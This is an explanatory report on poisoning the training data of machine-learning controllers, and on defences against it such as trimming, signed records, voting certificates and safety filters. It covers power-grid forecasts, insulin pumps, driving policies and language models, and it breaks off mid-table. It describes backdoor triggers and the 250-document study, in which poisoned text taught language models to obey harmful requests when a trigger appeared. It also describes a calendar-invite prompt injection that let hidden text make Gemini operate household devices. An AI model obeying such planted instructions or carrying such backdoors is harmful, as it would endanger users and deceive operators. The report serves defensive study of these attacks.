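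The 131% figure in the paper's abstract is for solar panels, not household demand. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar output is easier to attack because it follows a similar pattern in every home, so a harmful change learned from one home carries over to the others.

In a group of two, the attacker supplies half of the training data, which is far more than in most poisoning studies. The changes to the readings were also large, up to 0.9 on a normalised scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, as is common, many of the altered readings would look clearly implausible.

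Going from two homes to five cuts the attacker's share from half to a fifth. The error measure squares each mistake, so the effect on the error can shrink even more. But the 1.1% figure probably understates the remaining damage, because it is relative to clean groups of two, and clean groups of five may forecast better. The retraining result has a similar problem, since retraining might have improved the forecasts even if there had been no attack.

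Sievers and colleagues also planted a backdoor by altering only the data from 10:30 to 12:30 each day. With designed changes, the honest homes' demand forecasts became 9.1% less accurate during those two hours and 1.9% less accurate at other times. The time of day triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything to activate it. Using larger groups helped against this attack, but giving less weight to suspicious models did not.

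These percentages measure the size of the errors in individual homes, so they can't be converted into a shortfall in megawatts. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the operator adds the homes together, and a shortage requires most of them to point the same way. *Mind the Intention* (2026) comes closer to this problem with GridTroj, a backdoor attack that chooses false forecasts based on the harm they do to the operation of a local grid, instead of only aiming for a particular wrong number.

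Averaging also gives less protection against an attacker who controls several homes. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) considers attackers who add smart meters they control, and groups of homes that collude. An attacker who can change the numbers sent to the server, not just the training data, could exaggerate them to offset the averaging, although very large numbers would be easier to spot.

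Adding more clean data may not prevent a backdoor either. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were enough to create one, however large the dataset was. Those studies tested medical AI, so the result may not apply to demand forecasts.

### Early evidence from drug doses

In their 2018 warfarin experiment, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a linear regression model, which predicts a dose from a weighted sum of facts about the patient, such as genes and other medicines. They trained the model on a third of a 1,400-record sample, so a poisoning rate of 20% required only about 100 false records.

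| Share of patients | Change in predicted dose |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | at least 37% |
| 75% | at least 93% |
| 50% | at least 139% |
| 25% | at least 224% |
| 10% | at least 359% |

The paper's introduction describes the 93% figure as an average, but its table shows that the dose changed by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients. An increase of 139% would raise the median dose before the attack from 30 to 72 milligrams a week. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% or more for half the patients. The attacker didn't need the real training data, because false records designed using a substitute dataset did at least as much damage to the dose model.

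Jagielski and colleagues also developed a defence called TRIM, which fits the model only to the records that agree best with one another:

1. Estimate how many records are genuine, and choose that many at random.
2. Fit the model to the chosen records.
3. Measure how far every record, chosen or not, lies from the model's prediction.
4. Keep the records that lie closest, fit the model again, and repeat until the result stops improving.

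TRIM can fail on the five heating records from the two-level example. The household heated for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours as the days got colder, and the attacker changed the 5 to 0. If we assume that one record is false, TRIM starts by leaving out one day at random.

| Day left out first | Total squared error of the other four | Day with the worst fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 4 and 5 (tied) |
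| 3 | 8.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 5 (the false record) | 0 | 5 |

Leaving out day 5 gives a perfect fit, so TRIM stops with the right answer. But if it starts by leaving out day 1 or day 4, that day has the worst fit, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops with the false record still in the data. If it starts by leaving out day 3, it moves to day 4 and fails the same way. With so few records, a developer can try all five options and choose the one with the lowest error, but a large dataset has too many combinations to try.

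TRIM did much better on the real datasets. Its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, and it took a fraction of a second. Older methods that remove outliers sometimes made the damage worse, because the poisoned records resembled genuine ones. The researchers also proved a limit on the damage. If *α* is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of genuine ones, the best possible selection has an error on most of the genuine records of at most

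1 / (1 − *α*)

times the clean model's error. With one poisoned record for every five genuine ones, that is 1.25 times. The proof does not guarantee that TRIM will find the best selection, and the developer still has to estimate how many records are false.

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) followed with new attacks and defences for linear regression. Other researchers study models that keep learning. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works on guarantees against attackers who adapt as the model learns. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) calls poisoning in this setting largely unexplored and points out that most standard defences assume only a small share of the data is poisoned. That assumption can fail when a model learns mainly from recent records. If an attacker controls a patient's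 records for two weeks and the model learns only from those weeks, TRIM has no clean records to keep.

### How an insulin pump could learn the wrong dose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to absorb glucose from their blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin sends a reading every few minutes to a controller, which adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Most current products are hybrid systems, which adjust the background flow themselves but require the user to arrange a separate dose for each meal (Niu and Lam, 2025, *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*).

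The meal dose depends on how much carbohydrate the patient says the meal contains. A simple rule divides the reported grams by the meal ratio, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. In a hypothetical example, a patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and the correct ratio is 10 grams per unit, so the right dose is 6 units. That dose would bring glucose to 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and each extra unit would lower it by another 50 mg/dL.

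| Learned ratio | Dose | Glucose after the meal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 grams per unit | 7.5 units | 45 mg/dL |
| 10 grams per unit (correct) | 6 units | 120 mg/dL |
| 12 grams per unit | 5 units | 170 mg/dL |
| 15 grams per unit | 4 units | 220 mg/dL |

The healthy range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Low glucose can cause a seizure or death within hours, while high glucose usually does damage more slowly. The controller would reduce the background flow of insulin as glucose fell, but it can't remove insulin the pump has already delivered. If the background flow were 1 unit an hour, the controller would have to stop it for an hour and a half to withhold as much insulin as the extra 1.5 units.

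A controller that adjusts the ratio after each meal could learn the wrong value from false meal records. Suppose the patient eats 60 grams but the meal is recorded as 48 grams. The pump gives 4.8 units, and glucose ends up 60 mg/dL too high. The controller calculates that the meal needed 6 units, so it learns a ratio of 8 grams per unit. This ratio gives the right dose as long as the records stay 20% too low. But when a 60-gram meal is recorded correctly, the pump gives 7.5 units instead of 6.

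The overdose therefore comes after the false records stop, which would make the cause hard to find. An overdose could also happen without an attacker. *A machine-learning approach to predict postprandial hypoglycemia* notes that most patients have difficulty counting carbohydrates and that their mistakes lead to wrong doses. A parent who takes over the counting from a child could have the same effect as an attacker who stops altering the records.

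### No poisoning experiment on insulin delivery yet

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of an automated insulin system. Niu and Lam reviewed 76 papers on attacks and defences, published up to February 2025. They warn that attackers might influence a model during training, but they list no documented attack that does so.

Most existing experiments interfere with a system while it is running. In a test-rig experiment in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a phone app replaced a commercial glucose sensor's readings with false ones, and the system delivered more insulin. *On the Security of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* studies a controller trained by reinforcement learning. According to Niu and Lam, an earlier version of this study found that false readings of 400 mg/dL led to dangerously low glucose in over 40% of cases within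 a few hours.

These experiments show that a wrong input can cause a harmful dose, but not whether false records could teach a controller to give harmful doses when its readings are accurate, how many false records that would take, or whether the patient would notice first.

One reason for the gap may be that few insulin systems rely heavily on machine learning. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) reports that no automated insulin system used deep neural networks in 2024. This may change. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural-network controller kept patients in the healthy glucose range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established method, and needed a sixth of the computation.

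### Shared models and personal models

In a demand forecast shared by 1,000 homes, one home that supplies false data has a thousandth of the influence. A personal insulin model is trained on one patient's records, so anyone who controls those records controls all of its training data. Retraining on local data worked well for the honest homes, but it would make the insulin model worse because the patient's own records are poisoned.

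A personal model limits how far the damage spreads, because an attacker has to poison each patient's model separately. If a manufacturer trained one model on data from all its users, each attacker would have less influence, but a successful attack could affect everyone. Jagielski and colleagues warned in 2018 that a few devices sending false measurements could affect a model used for many patients.

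The error is also easier to discover in the electricity system than in the insulin system. A grid operator can compare each forecast with the electricity that customers used. A patient's glucose after a meal depends not only on the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio but also on exercise, illness, stress and how accurately the patient counted the carbohydrates, so a bad result doesn't necessarily mean the ratio is wrong.

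### Grid reserves and dose limits

A reserve works whatever caused the forecast error. In the earlier example, 50 megawatts of reserve would have covered the whole error, but the operator would have to pay for the extra 10 megawatts even on days when nobody needed them. An attacker who knew the size of the reserve could also aim for a slightly larger error.

Dose limits serve a similar purpose for insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues built a system that compares a machine-learning model's doses with those of a simple controller, which reacts only to measured glucose and the insulin already delivered. The system lets the model give up to three hours' worth of background insulin more than the simple controller would, and cuts the model's dose if it would exceed that limit.

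The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients with a model made to give ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the time patients spent with blood sugar in the healthy range fell from 88% to 0%, and the overdoses would probably have killed them. With the limit, they spent 78% of their time in range, though this average doesn't show how much of the other 22% was spent with dangerously low blood sugar. The limit had little effect on a well-behaved model, reducing time in range by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the age group.

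The researchers tested the limit against a malicious model, but it should work the same way against a model that has learned from false records to overdose patients. It is less certain to stop a small error. For a patient who receives 1 unit of background insulin an hour, a limit equal to three hours' worth would be 3 units, which would not block the extra 1.5 units in the meal example. Niu and Lam describe a similar weakness in commercial pumps, whose fixed limits can allow doses that are normal for most people but harmful to a particular patient at a particular time.

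Limiting what the controller may learn would deal with the meal example more directly. If a doctor set the ratio at 10 grams per unit and the controller could change it by no more than 10%, the ratio could fall no lower than 9. The controller would then give 6.7 units for the 60-gram meal, and glucose would fall to about 87 mg/dL, still in the healthy range. But a patient whose needs changed by more than 10%, for instance during an illness, would have to ask the doctor for a new setting.

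## Checking the data and limiting the controller

A dose limit acts only after an insulin model has learned to overdose. Developers can also act earlier by protecting the training records, training the model so that a few bad recordings have little effect, and testing the finished controller. Each defence assumes something about the attacker, so developers usually need more than one.

### Signed records

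A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. If someone edits one temperature in a heating log, the log's code changes, and a developer who kept the original code can detect the edit by comparing the two. But an intruder who can replace the log may also be able to replace a code stored beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

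*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. It also recommends recording the data's history in a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, and limiting who can access the data. These measures would help against the labelling firm in the driving-log attack. If the car signed its steering commands as it recorded them, any command the firm altered would no longer match its signature.

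A signature proves who supplied a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is trustworthy. The NSA likewise says that signed labels on photographs and video cannot show by themselves whether the content is true. If a robot operator deliberately drops parts, the demonstrations will still be correctly signed. But a developer who discovers the sabotage can use the signatures to find and remove everything that operator recorded, then retrain the policy.

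Protecting data can also conflict with checking it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies for industrial plants, warns that collecting operating data in one place helps intruders plan a more precise attack. Federated learning, which the NSA lists among its privacy measures, avoids collecting the data in one place, but it also prevents central inspection of the records.

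### Checks against physics and outlier removal

A plausibility check compares each record with what physics allows. If a log shows a car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second but moving only 12 metres in the next second, at least one entry is wrong. In *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues describe this kind of comparison for machines in operation. A model of the machine predicts the next reading, and a difference between the predicted and actual readings that exceeds a threshold suggests a fault or an attack. A developer can run the same comparison on stored training data.

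The threshold is hard to choose. If sensor errors follow a bell curve and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations, about 0.27% of untampered readings will set it off. A sensor that takes 100 readings a second would cause a false alarm roughly every four seconds. One system that Mertoguno and colleagues describe instead adds up the discrepancies over a time window, so random errors tend to cancel while persistent ones accumulate. An attacker who knows the threshold can still stay below it, and checking data against physical laws cannot detect a false temperature preference.

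Outlier removal needs no physical model, but it relies on poisoned records looking unusual, and in the traffic-jam study they did not. Deleting the most unusual 1% of the genuine situations would remove about 800 of them and still leave the typical triggers in the data. A check that compares each action with its scene would miss the red-square attack by Kalra and colleagues, because all the recorded actions were correct.

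### Training with a trusted reference set

Robust estimation reduces the influence of suspect records during training. Trimming, which worked well on the warfarin data, drops the records that fit worst. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, keep every recording but give each a weight. They first train a classifier to tell a verified set of recordings from the main dataset. If the classifier gives a recording the probability *d* of belonging to the verified set, its weight in training is

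*w* = *d* / (1 − *d*)

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2. A recording with *d* = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with *d* = 0.01 gets about 0.01.

They tested the method on four simulated robots, corrupting the recordings by adding noise to the actions or sensor readings, shuffling sequences, or reversing rewards. The policies kept more than 80% of the performance they had with clean data when up to 60% of the recordings were corrupt. When every recording had noisy actions, one robot still scored above 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary behaviour cloning.

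That last result is puzzling, because there were no clean recordings left to give more weight, and the verified set was used only to calculate the weights. The paper's theory doesn't cover this case. Its guarantee is independent of the share of corrupt data, *α*, only if the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − *α*), so a maximum of 2 covers at most 50% corrupt data.

The tests also did not include a hidden trigger. The classifier might easily learn to recognise a red square that never appears in the verified set, but a trigger made of ordinary driving would be harder to recognise. Verification also takes a lot of work. The researchers set aside 20% of the expert recordings, and the same share of the robot dataset in *AIRoA MoMa* would be about 3,200 hours.

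### A guarantee based on votes

A certificate is a proof that an attack below a certain size cannot change the outcome. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, developed the first such framework for offline reinforcement learning. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Divide the recordings into separate groups. A fixed formula assigns each recording using only that recording's own contents.
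2. Train one policy on each group.
3. In every situation, let the policies vote and carry out the most popular action.

Suppose action *a* wins with *n*ₐ votes. For every other action *b*, let *n*_b be its votes, and let *t*_b be 1 if *b* would win a tie with *a*, and 0 otherwise. The certificate for that situation is

*K* = ⌊(*n*ₐ − max(*n*_b + *t*_b)) / 2⌋

where the maximum is over all the other actions and the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem states that if the training data change by at most *K* recordings, the vote still selects *a*. Adding or removing a recording counts as one change. Replacing one counts as two, because it can affect both the group that loses a recording and the group that gains one.

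For example, suppose 38 of 50 policies vote to brake and 12 vote to keep going, and the car brakes on a tie. Then *K* is 13. Each change affects only one group, so 13 changes can switch at most 13 votes. At worst, the vote would be 25 to 25, and the car would still brake. This holds whatever the attacker puts in the added recordings.

A developer can use the certificate without having a clean dataset, because the theorem also applies in reverse, from the poisoned data to the original. If the attacker made no more than *K* changes, a policy trained on the original data would have chosen the same action, even when a trigger is present.

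On a simulated motorway, Wu and colleagues found that 50 voting policies tolerated an average of about seven changes per decision. Together, the policies drove about as well as a single policy trained on all the data, with an average reward of 29.05 compared with 28.90. Some decisions have no protection, since a 25–25 split can change with one vote. A variant that counts votes from several recent moments can widen the margin, but on a busy motorway, where a car has to change its action quickly, the reward fell to 13.43 with a window of four moments.

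The certificate can cover changes to at most half as many recordings as there are policies, which is a small number compared with most datasets. One of the video games in the study had 121,892 recordings. Tolerating changes to 1% of them would take more than 2,400 policies, each trained on about 50 recordings. Tolerating the five poisoned demonstrations in the robot-arm study would take fewer policies, but splitting the data among 50 policies would leave each with only about ten demonstrations. The method also requires a fixed list of actions, such as braking or changing lane, and cannot certify a continuous joint movement.

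### A guarantee based on noise

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) extended certificates to continuous actions. They added random noise during training to limit the influence of each recording, then proved a minimum for the policy's average total reward. On a simulated running robot, the noise lowered the score without poisoning from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on how much they added.

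In the game Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half the normal reward with up to 7.17% of the recordings poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Liu and colleagues used 976 recordings, so 7.17% is about 70. COPA's 0.008% would be less than one of those recordings. It presumably refers to the game's original 121,892 recordings, where it means about ten. The new method therefore seems to tolerate about seven times as many poisoned recordings, although the percentages differ by a factor of about 900.

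A guaranteed minimum reward is also weaker than a safety guarantee, because a car could collect half its usual reward and then crash. DP-SGD, which uses the same basic technique, failed against the driving-log attack, which poisoned at least 10% of the data.

### Searching for triggers and testing in simulation

After training, a developer can search for a small change to the input that makes the policy choose the same action in many situations. Software typically starts with a random patch on the image and adjusts it repeatedly to strengthen the effect. If a very small patch is enough, the policy may contain a backdoor. The developer has to assume what form the trigger takes, so a search for patches will not find a trigger that is a manoeuvre or a time of day.

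When a policy has few inputs, a developer can test almost every combination. The triggers for the traffic-jam policy depended on two speeds and a gap. Testing both speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second and the gap from 0 to 20 metres, in steps of 0.1, gives about two million combinations. A computer could run them all through such a small network in seconds. The developer would look for cases where the car accelerates even though it is close to the car ahead and closing in. This would probably reveal the crash trigger unless it falls between the tested values. The congestion trigger would be harder to recognise, because gentle braking is often reasonable. An exhaustive search is impossible for a policy that uses camera images.

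Driving in simulation tests the whole closed loop, but it can reveal the effect of a trigger only if the trigger occurs. If two cars pass together in 0.13% of passing events, as in the American traffic recordings, a test would need about 3,540 such events for a 99% chance of including that trigger. At 20 events a day, this would take 177 days on a real road, though a simulator could run much faster. The estimate applies only if simulated drivers perform the manoeuvre as often as real ones do, and drivers on a single-lane ring never overtake. A better test is to search for manoeuvres by the simulated cars that make the policy fail. The developer should also avoid building the simulator from the suspect data.

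### The Simplex design

Engineers can use a safety filter without finding the poisoned data. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complicated controller normally runs the machine while a simple one, which engineers have verified, stands by. A separate program checks each command and switches to the simple controller if the command could put the machine in a state where the simple controller couldn't keep it safe.

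There is usually time for these checks. Mertoguno and colleagues note that mechanical parts respond over milliseconds or seconds, while controllers typically repeat their calculations between 1 and 500 times a second. At 50 checks a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 40 centimetres between checks.

They also describe a related defence for robotic vehicles. An extra control unit with no outside connection runs independently written software, and a monitor compares its output with the original controller's. The comparison can detect tampering, but a learned policy often differs from a simple controller because it is better. Simplex allows such differences as long as they are safe.

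A simpler filter allows only certain commands in each operating mode. Mertoguno and colleagues give the example of a ship that cannot drop anchor while travelling at more than 5 knots.

The backup must not share the main controller's weakness. Mertoguno and colleagues warn that a cyberattack can make several redundant components fail at once. If a developer trained both controllers on the same poisoned recordings, switching between them might achieve nothing.

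### A safe following distance

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, but the car behind first travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. It therefore needs a gap of at least 10 metres, and a filter can override the policy and brake whenever the gap is smaller.

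In general, the gap needed is

*s*_min = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*_L²/(2*b*_L)

where *v* is the speed of the car behind, *τ* its reaction time and *b* its maximum braking. *v*_L and *b*_L are the speed and maximum braking of the car in front. If the formula gives a negative number, the cars need only enough room not to touch. In the table, the car behind is travelling at 20 metres per second, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s² unless stated otherwise.

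| Situation | Gap needed |
| --- | --- |
| Car in front also at 20 m/s | 10 m |
| Same, but the car behind can brake at only 6 m/s² | 18.3 m |
| Car in front at 15 m/s | 20.9 m |
| Car in front stationary | 35 m |

These gaps leave the bumpers just touching, so a real filter needs a margin. They are also enough only if the car behind holds its speed while it reacts. If its policy accelerates at 2 m/s² during that half second, the required gap grows from 10 metres to 12.8.

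### Control barrier functions

Slamming on the brakes at 9.9 metres and releasing them at 10 would be uncomfortable and could be dangerous. A control barrier function makes the response gradual. The engineer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

*dh/dt* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the system starts safe and always satisfies the inequality, *h* never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy requested.

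For two cars at similar speeds, a simple choice is *h* = *s* − 0.5*v*, where *s* is the gap in metres. With *α* = 1 per second and the car in front holding its speed, the inequality limits the acceleration of the car behind to

2 × [(*v*_L − *v*) + (*s* − 0.5*v*)]

The table shows this limit in m/s² when the car behind is travelling at 20 m/s. A negative limit means the car must brake at least that hard.

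| Gap | Car in front 2 m/s slower | Same speed | Car in front 2 m/s faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 m | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 m | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 m | −8 | −4 | 0 |

When the car is travelling at the same speed as the one ahead and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter allows it at a gap of 12 metres. At 10 metres the filter makes the car hold its speed, and at 8 metres it makes the car brake at 4 m/s².

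The guarantee depends on choosing a suitable *h* and having strong enough brakes. With a stationary car 35 metres ahead, this simple *h* would still permit acceleration, although the controlled car already needs all 35 metres to stop. A filter for general traffic would have to include the difference between the two cars' braking distances, as the longer formula does.

### What the filter can and cannot stop

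In the crash attack on the ring road, the automated car was 2.17 metres behind the car ahead, travelling at 3.99 m/s while the car ahead travelled at 2.23 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, it needed a gap of 2.9 metres, so the filter would already have been braking. Even if the filter had started braking only at 2.17 metres, the cars would have stayed about 1 metre apart, provided the attacker held a steady speed and the automated car did not speed up before its brakes took effect.

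| Attack | Effect of a following-distance filter |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerating into the car ahead | prevents the collision |
| Causing a traffic jam | none, because the gaps stay safe |
| Sudden braking | none, because the danger comes from behind |
| Sudden left turn | none, unless the filter also checks the sides |
| Hiding a delivery rider | depends on how the filter detects people |

A filter rule against needless braking could block a necessary stop, because the filter may not know why the policy is braking. For example, the policy's camera may be the only one that has detected a child. Blocking a necessary stop could kill someone, whereas braking too often causes delays and sometimes rear-end collisions. The congestion attack should therefore be detected by monitoring traffic, which can reveal that jams keep forming behind the same car.

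The filter also fails if its information about people comes from the poisoned model. A filter that relied on the forecast in the delivery-rider attack would treat the road as empty. *Safety in Embodied AI* warns that errors in perception spread to planning and action. The filter needs its own detector, such as a radar that measures distance directly. A second camera model is less useful if it was trained on the same recordings.

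Poisoned data can even make the filter unsafe by changing a single number in its formula. Suppose both cars can brake at 8 m/s², but altered traffic records lead the engineer to assume that drivers never brake harder than 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the required gap drops from 10 metres to 1.7 metres. The filter would then apply its rule correctly and still allow a crash. Vehicle tests are a safer source for this limit than recordings of how people usually drive.

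### The cost of false alarms

A filter that brakes for no reason creates a hazard. If it did so once every 10,000 kilometres, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50 kilometres a day would brake unnecessarily five times a day. Attacks are rare, so nearly all the alarms would be false, and people might ignore them or switch the filter off. The language-model judges in *PROTEA* also raised false alarms about harmless household plans.

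CISA warns that false alarms in industrial plants can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make mistakes. It also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. This is a reason to use a simple automatic controller as the backup instead of expecting a person to take over within seconds.

Better rules can reduce false alarms. If another driver merges 8 metres ahead but is pulling away at 2 metres per second, a fixed 10-metre rule makes the car brake, while the barrier function in the table only stops it from accelerating. Neither rule can stop a hostile driver from repeatedly cutting in to force the car to brake, an attack that requires no poisoned data.

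### Whether cleaning the data removes the rare cases

Removing recordings that look suspicious may remove the ones most needed to train a controller. Suppose a company has a million driving recordings, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian stepping into the road. An outlier check that removes only about 1% of all the recordings could still remove 600 of these emergencies, because they contain hard braking and swerving.

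Weighting has a similar effect. Pandian and Baheri suggest taking the verified recordings from commissioning or supervised operation, when emergencies may be uncommon. The classifier could then treat genuine emergencies as unlike the verified data and give them almost no weight.

A certificate that limits the effect of poisoned recordings necessarily limits the effect of genuine ones too. If a decision is certified to stay the same when any ten recordings change, then ten genuine recordings of a rare hazard cannot have changed it either. In a system of 50 voting policies, ten such recordings are used to train at most ten policies, and the other 40 can outvote them.

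Developers can reduce the loss by sending unusual recordings to a reviewer instead of deleting them, and by keeping those that independent sensors confirm. They can also stage emergencies on a closed track and sign the recordings. With 500 staged recordings, each of the 50 policies would learn from about ten, and an attacker would need to poison many of the groups to reverse the vote. For hazards that nobody has recorded or staged, the car has to rely on the safety filter, which can brake for an obstacle even if the policy was never trained on one like it.

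## Real incidents, access to training data, and legal duties

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public record of poisoned training data harming a car, robot, power grid, heating system or insulin pump outside an experiment. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps one of the fullest lists of attacks on AI, *ATLAS* (2020). The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 68 case studies. In 50, researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible. The other 18 are real incidents, of which only two involved data poisoning, and neither of those involved a physical control system.

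One of the two is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In the other, somebody flooded VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, with altered copies of one ransomware program. Some copies could not run but still counted as the same ransomware family, so a malware detector trained on them could learn from useless examples. Most of the remaining incidents involve faked identities, stolen accounts or malicious software.

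This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. If a car trained on poisoned data braked for no apparent reason, the cause would look like an ordinary fault. To discover the poisoning, investigators would need the training data and a reason to search it.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, perhaps because the chatbot Tay was so well known. Of the 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. The interviews did not measure how often attacks occur.

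### Tay and the 99 phones

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it abusive messages, and it began to produce similar abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay supplied its training data, so nobody had to break in to poison it. A heating controller that learns from a building's occupants is open to the same kind of attack. But Tay controlled nothing physical and had no hidden trigger. It misbehaved in public, so Microsoft found out at once.

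The artist Simon Weckert faked a traffic jam on Google Maps by pulling a handcart with 99 phones along a street. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The jam appeared only while the cart was moving. Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* describes a green street turning red and the app sending drivers another way. This is plausible, but the source describes an artwork and does not report traffic measurements.

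Weckert's phones supplied false live data, and there is no sign that any model trained on that data. The false jam could last only while the phones kept reporting it, whereas a poisoned model remains faulty after the attacker leaves. If a traffic forecasting model later trained on that day's records, the jam would become poisoned data, though one false jam among years of records would have little effect.

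A 2025 demonstration in MITRE's catalogue is more relevant to home heating. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it read the invitation, and the hidden instructions could then make it operate connected windows, lights and boilers. This attack also used a deceptive input and did not alter the training data.

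| Event | What people altered | Did a model learn from it? | Physical effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay | messages to a chatbot | yes | none |
| VirusTotal | shared malware files | not known | none |
| 99 phones | live location data | no sign of it | perhaps some diverted drivers |
| Gemini test | a calendar invitation | no | control of household devices |

### How hard it is to reach the data

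Attackers can most easily get access to training data where developers accept it from strangers, and nothing guarantees that these contributors are honest. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) describes LeRobot, an open-source robotics library whose users share recordings made in laboratories and homes.

Many large datasets are lists of links, so the content can change after somebody has checked it and before a developer downloads it. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found that some of the linked web domains had expired and were for sale. For each of ten popular datasets, an attacker could have bought enough domains to carry out a poisoning attack. A collection of human video published as links would have the same weakness unless its publisher supplied a hash of each file.

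Outsiders can sometimes get into private storage. In 2020 a configuration error at the facial recognition company Clearview AI gave an outside researcher the keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the system misidentify people. In 2023 the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed stores of packaged software, about 70% of which let outsiders change the contents. The stores held over 1,000 AI models, so an attacker could have replaced a finished model without poisoning any data.

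Robots that keep learning after delivery give attackers another opportunity to poison training data. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, consider a developer who trains a general model and then adapts it using recordings from each robot in service. They argue that these local recordings are easier to reach than the original training data. An attacker could compromise the robot's logging software or the service that collects the logs.

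A car company's own driving logs are harder to alter. An outsider would have to break in, work for a labelling firm or drive near the company's cars. Driving nearby requires no special access, but eight hours of it would equal only about 0.002% of the 447,000 hours in Waymo's study. Whether that is enough depends on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or just a certain number of examples.

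### The 250-document study

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

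The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four sizes of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
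| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The backdoors were simple, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

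Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any data into the training set. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. This is a fair point about web text, but the number of recordings matters more for robot data, because a stranger may find it easy to upload three recordings but hard to upload 3,000 without attracting attention.

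### Whether the result applies to robots and cars

Bühler and Schutera tested data poisoning on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They added one or three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones. In the poisoned recordings, they began the instruction with the word "!Imperio" and replaced the arm's movements with a single fixed position.

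| Poisoned recordings | Job completed, no trigger | Job completed, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
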